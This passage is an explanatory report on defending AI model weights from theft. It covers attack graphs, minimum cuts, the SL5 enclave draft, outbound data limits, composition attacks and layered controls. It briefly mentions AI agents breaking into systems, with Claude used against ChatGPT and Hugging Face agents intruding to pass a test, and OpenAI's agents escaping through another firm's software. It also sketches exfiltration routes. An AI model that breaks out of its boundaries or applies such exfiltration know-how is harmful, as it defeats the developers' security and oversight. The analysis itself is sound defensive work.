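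Bug-hunting programmes could supply similar numbers for attacks on AI companies. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reports one success from such a programme. If a developer also published how many testers had tried and failed, outsiders could estimate the success rate.

The public cases are a poor basis for comparing companies. Much of what is known about Anthropic comes from its own risk report, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. OpenAI explained its part in the July break-in after the victim had disclosed it publicly. A company with no incidents on record may have excellent security, but it may also have poor monitoring or not disclose its incidents.

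The recorded intrusions also don't show what developers most need to know, which is whether a limit on outgoing data or a requirement for a second person's approval would stop an intruder from copying terabytes of weights. Neither case shows an intruder attempting this, because the Hugging Face agents wanted to pass a test and the contractors wanted to use a model.

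## Which protections close the most routes to the weights?

No developer has the money or staff to fix every weakness in its attack graph. A developer only needs to close enough steps that no complete route to the weights remains. Analysts call such a set of steps a cut, and the minimum cut is the one that takes the least money and staff to close.

The table below lists the effort needed to close each step in the invented company with eight routes to its weights. The units are arbitrary and could stand for weeks of staff time.

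| Step | Cost of closing it |
|---|---|
| Outside to employee laptop | 9 |
| Outside to vendor account | 4 |
| Laptop to build system | 5 |
| Laptop to research cluster | 5 |
| Vendor account to inference servers | 4 |
| Build system to research cluster | 4 |
| Build system to inference servers | 4 |
| Research cluster to weight store | 3 |
| Inference servers to weight store | 4 |
| Weight store to a copy sent over the network | 2 |
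| Weight store to a copy carried out of the building | 3 |

The company could close both entries, both approaches to the weight store, or both exits. The next table compares these three options with closing only the direct connection from the laptop to the research cluster. The last column adds an employee whose job includes opening the weights.

| Steps closed | Cost | Routes left | Routes left with the employee |
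|---|---|---|---|
| Both entries | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Both approaches | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Both exits | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop to research cluster only | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Each of the three cuts closes two steps, so counting steps would not help the company choose between them. Closing the exits costs the least of the three, at 5. Closing the laptop's connection to the cluster also costs 5 but leaves six of the original eight routes open.

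### Why no cut is cheaper

To confirm that no other combination costs less, the company could check all 2,048 possible sets of steps. The max-flow min-cut theorem, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in 1956, offers a quicker way. If each step is a pipe whose capacity equals the cost of closing it, the most water that can flow from the outside to the stolen copies equals the cost of the minimum cut.

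In the example, three units of water can flow through the laptop and the research cluster to the weight store, and two more through the vendor account and the inference servers. Two units then leave the weight store over the network and three by the physical exit. Closing a step that costs 3 stops at most three units, so stopping all five must cost at least 5. Closing the two exits costs exactly 5, so it is the cheapest possible cut, though others may cost the same. Computers can do this calculation quickly even for networks with a million connections.

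The employee affects the choice of protection more than the prices do. This person starts at the weight store, past both entries and both approaches, so only blocking the exits still works. That would fail too if the same employee administered the exits, which is a good reason to require a second person's approval for any change to them.

The company may also need some of these steps for its own work. If it can't close either exit, the minimum cut against outsiders rises from 5 to 7, the total for closing both approaches. If its researchers also need the connection from the cluster to the weight store, the minimum cut is 13, the same as for closing both entries. No company can close its network exit completely, because the model's answers have to leave through it. In practice, closing this exit means letting answers out while blocking a multi-terabyte file.

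### When one measure affects many steps

In the example, closing each step has its own cost and doesn't affect the other steps. In practice, one protective measure often stops the same technique in many places. A step may also have several prerequisites. Opening the weights, for example, may require both an administrator's login and an encryption key. An attack is then a set of steps that all have to work, and the defender has to remove at least one step from each set.

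In 2002, Jha, Sheyner and Wing proved in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* that finding the smallest set of attack techniques to remove to block every route is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, and therefore NP-complete.

The problem is hard because the same technique can appear on many connections in a graph of all possible states, since an attacker can often gain the prerequisites in several orders and combinations. Removing the technique closes all of those connections at once, but an ordinary minimum cut cannot account for this because it counts each connection separately. If each connection needed its own protective measure, the standard calculation would still work, even with the prerequisites.

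A simple shortcut is to keep choosing the measure that stops the most remaining attacks. Suppose a company faces six attacks and can choose from three measures:

| Measure | Attacks it stops |
|---|---|
| Physical keys at login | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Only approved software may run | 1, 2, 3 |
| Approval by a second person | 4, 5, 6 |

The shortcut starts with the physical keys because they stop four attacks. Attacks 3 and 6 remain, so the company also has to buy the other two measures, which would have been enough on their own.

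If no measure stops more than d attacks, the shortcut is guaranteed to need at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times the smallest possible number of measures, which is about 2.1 times for d = 4 and 7.5 times for d = 1,000. Jha and colleagues also show that a plan is easy to check by deleting every step it stops and seeing whether the attacker can still reach the goal. A company can therefore test its security plan against its graph even if it can't prove that no smaller plan exists.

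### Stolen logins at a very large organisation

The largest early application was *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), which studied "identity snowball attacks" at an organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. In these attacks, an intruder who controls one computer uses the logins of the people working on it to take over other computers, then repeats the process there. The study's graph had about 4.5 million connections.

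The Heat-ray study took a random sample of 1,000 machines on which somebody had logged in. From 981 of them, an attacker could have reached more than 1,000 other machines. The Heat-ray software proposed changes, such as removing a large group's administrator rights, and learned from the answers which kinds of change were acceptable. Because there was no single target to protect, it looked for a few changes that would separate large parts of the network, using a method related to the minimum cut.

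| Stage | Sampled machines that could reach more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| Before any changes | 981 of 1,000 |
| After one round | 453 of 1,000 |
| After ten rounds | 41 of 1,000 |

The first round needed only 78 approved changes, though one change could cover many connections. Over the ten rounds, Heat-ray made 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were practical under guidelines the researchers had developed with the organisation's administrators. The exercise took less than three hours, mostly spent reading proposals.

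Dunagan and colleagues also tried simpler rules that ranked accounts and groups by their own properties, which is close to working from a list. They allowed each rule about as many proposals as Heat-ray had for that type of change:

| Rule | Sampled machines that could still reach more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| Remove administrator rights from groups with many members and many machines | More than 503 |
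| Restrict powerful accounts to one machine each | More than 776 |
| Both rules together | More than 240 |
| Heat-ray | 41 |

This is good evidence that a graph can find more useful changes than a ranked list, because both methods used data from the same network. It is weaker evidence about security, because the researchers applied the changes to a model of the network and measured the result in the same model. No attacker tested whether there were any routes the model had missed. The researchers also doubted that the number could reach zero, since powerful administrators have to log in somewhere.

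### A minimum cut of eight

More recent work focuses on Active Directory, the Microsoft service that most large companies use to manage accounts and permissions. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) quotes the Microsoft security executive John Lambert: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." Administrators and attackers now often draw such graphs with ready-made software.

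One graph in the thesis, from a real organisation, has 125,444 points and 1,195,432 connections. The minimum cut separating its ordinary accounts and machines from the most powerful ones was only eight connections. If each took an hour to remove, administrators could in theory finish in a working day.

They would probably need longer, because people need some of the connections for their work. Ngo therefore designed software that shows an administrator one complete route at a time and asks which connection to remove. With simulated administrators, it needed about 18.5 proposals on average, more than twice the size of the minimum cut. This figure is uncertain because Ngo had to guess from names and labels how powerful many of the accounts and machines were.

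Asking about whole routes worked much better than asking about single connections. On one artificial network, with ten questions allowed, Ngo's method separated the two sides in 504 of 512 trials. An earlier method, which asked administrators to accept or reject one connection at a time, succeeded in 96. However, Ngo's method assumes that every route contains a connection the administrator is willing to give up. If the company needs every permission on a route, the method can't remove that route. Ngo suggests placing decoy systems on such routes to detect an intruder.

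A cut also goes out of date. The graph changes whenever someone gets a new permission or a powerful administrator logs in to an ordinary machine, and a new route may appear. A company that found its eight connections in October would have to repeat the calculation in November.

When a company can't block every route to the weights, it has to decide which to leave open. Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, assume that the attacker sees which connections the defender has blocked and takes the best remaining route. If the best route succeeds 10 per cent of the time and the next best 8 per cent, blocking only the best lowers the risk by two percentage points, and a company that assumed a reduction of ten points would badly overestimate the value of the block.

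Guo and colleagues proved that choosing the best connections to block is NP-hard even if all routes are short. Their methods still handled artificial networks with tens of thousands of points, because these networks resemble trees, with most permissions following the organisation chart and limited exceptions. An AI developer's network may be less orderly if researchers move between projects and share computing clusters, so the methods might not run as fast there.

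### Isolated rooms for the weights

The SL5 draft standard applies the idea of a choke point to the design of the network itself. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas that contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave is in a single building, inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. The main requirements correspond to the three cuts in the example:

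| Part of the route | Requirement in the draft |
|---|---|
| Entry from outside | No external network connections; screening of all incoming data |
| Approach to the weights | Only tested and signed programs may run in the enclave; no interactive programming there |
| Network exit | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| Physical exit | Two authorised people present at all times; entrances with interlocking doors |

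At 1 megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports compressing a small model 16-fold with little loss of quality. The same reduction would shorten this transfer to about a day and a half.

Anthropic's 2025 outbound limits work partly through detection, whereas the draft's hardware limit should hold even if nobody notices the theft. Each approach partly depends on the other. A hard limit of 1 megabyte per second only delays a thief who can stay for a month, and an alarm is of little use if nobody reads it until the file is gone.

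The limit must also let out enough data for the model to serve its users. In *Aggressive Compression*, an average text user receives ten pages a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes, so one megabyte per second would serve nearly three million users. A service with 300 million users would need a hundred times that rate, and a thief with full use of that connection could remove two terabytes in less than six hours. Serving pictures and video would require a much higher rate, which would make theft faster still.

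Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. That condition is more plausible for their main case, a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, than for a public chatbot. The enclave could discard the model's intermediate reasoning and release only results. It could also send out short research plans for weaker models elsewhere to carry out. The draft doesn't specify the limit, which would depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

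Running the same model in several enclaves can weaken the protection. A thief who controlled ten of them could take a different tenth of the file from each, which would cut the time needed from 23 days to just over two. The company therefore has to consider the total rate at which a model's weights can leave all its enclaves, as well as the limit on each one.

The network limit also makes it more important to guard the physical exits. Under the draft, any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the limit must go on encrypted disks. This could make it impractical to train one model across several distant buildings, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. It also means that employees regularly carry copies of the weights through doors where such copies would otherwise not be allowed. A stolen disk is useless without the key, so a thief's easiest route may be to target whoever controls the keys.

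Nobody has yet shown that a leading developer can work under the draft plan. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach SL5. The group thinks companies on their present course will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

### Harmless operations that leak together

Even if an enclave runs only approved programs, an intruder may be able to combine them to steal the weights. Suppose one program reads small parts of the weights to check for errors and another sends numerical results out of the enclave. Each is harmless alone, but an intruder who runs them together many times could send out the weights piece by piece. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack.

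Reviewing the programs one at a time is the same mistake as rating attack vectors one at a time. An attack graph can also leave out the problem, because its author has no reason to include an operation that the company allows. To show the problem, the graph would need to record what each operation provides to the next, even where no software flaw or stolen password is involved.

Current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent composition attacks. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies. The chips could check that operations run only in an approved order, or the company could join operations into larger units and examine each unit as a whole. It is unclear whether either remedy is practical for ordinary training and research.

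A limit on how fast data can leave the network is most valuable against combinations of attacks that defenders did not anticipate, because the stolen data still has to pass through the same slow connection. It would not help against a combination that reveals something short, such as an encryption key or a description of a training method.

Protecting the weights inside the chips could close further routes. In confidential computing, data stays encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, so controlling the rest of the machine doesn't reveal it. More than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Such hardware takes years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the protection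 on current commercial chips is not designed to withstand physical attacks.

### One strong exit or several layers?

So far, closing a step has meant blocking every attempt at it. Suppose instead that each control stops 90 per cent of attempts, controls work independently, and an attacker tries every available option once. An attacker who has reached the weights then has a 19 per cent chance of getting a copy out through at least one of the two exits (1 − 0.9²).

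The next table shows what the company could gain by adding more controls, assuming a second control costs as much as the first. "Outsider" means an attacker who has already reached both the research cluster and the inference servers.

| Controls | Cost | Outsider's chance | Chance of an employee with access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at each exit | 5 | 19% | 19% |
| One at each exit and each approach | 12 | 3.6% | 19% |
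| Two at each exit | 10 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Two at each exit, one at each approach | 17 | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Under these assumptions, the company should strengthen the exits before it protects the approaches. Two controls at each exit cost less than one at every exit and every approach, and they also work against the employee. A company can therefore achieve defence in depth by layering controls at the exits rather than along the whole route.

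The weak assumption is that controls fail independently, because two controls at the same exit are more likely to share a supplier, a piece of software or an administrator than two controls in different parts of the company. The draft standard addresses this for links between buildings by requiring two encryption devices from different manufacturers. RAND's requirement for two independent layers at SL3 has the same purpose.

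In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in another firm's software, which shows the risk of relying on a boundary. A limit on outgoing data would be a different kind of boundary, and simple hardware probably has fewer flaws than a large program. But its designers can still make mistakes, and people still have to install and maintain it.

A control should detect attackers as well as block them. *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025) models an attack in which each step can succeed, fail or lead to detection. Only detection ends the attack, and after a failure the attacker can try another route. If half of the blocked attempts at the first exit in the example led to detection, the attacker's chance of getting a copy out would fall from 19 to 14.5 per cent.

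Controls further from the exit can give staff more time to react. In the earlier burglary, the alarm at the disks came too late. These controls also protect assets that the exit limit does not. A stolen research idea may fit into a short message, and an intruder who wants to sabotage a model doesn't need to remove anything. RAND likewise considers a broad set of security practices necessary to avoid significant gaps.

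For the weights themselves, the exits are the best place to start, provided that every copy is behind them.
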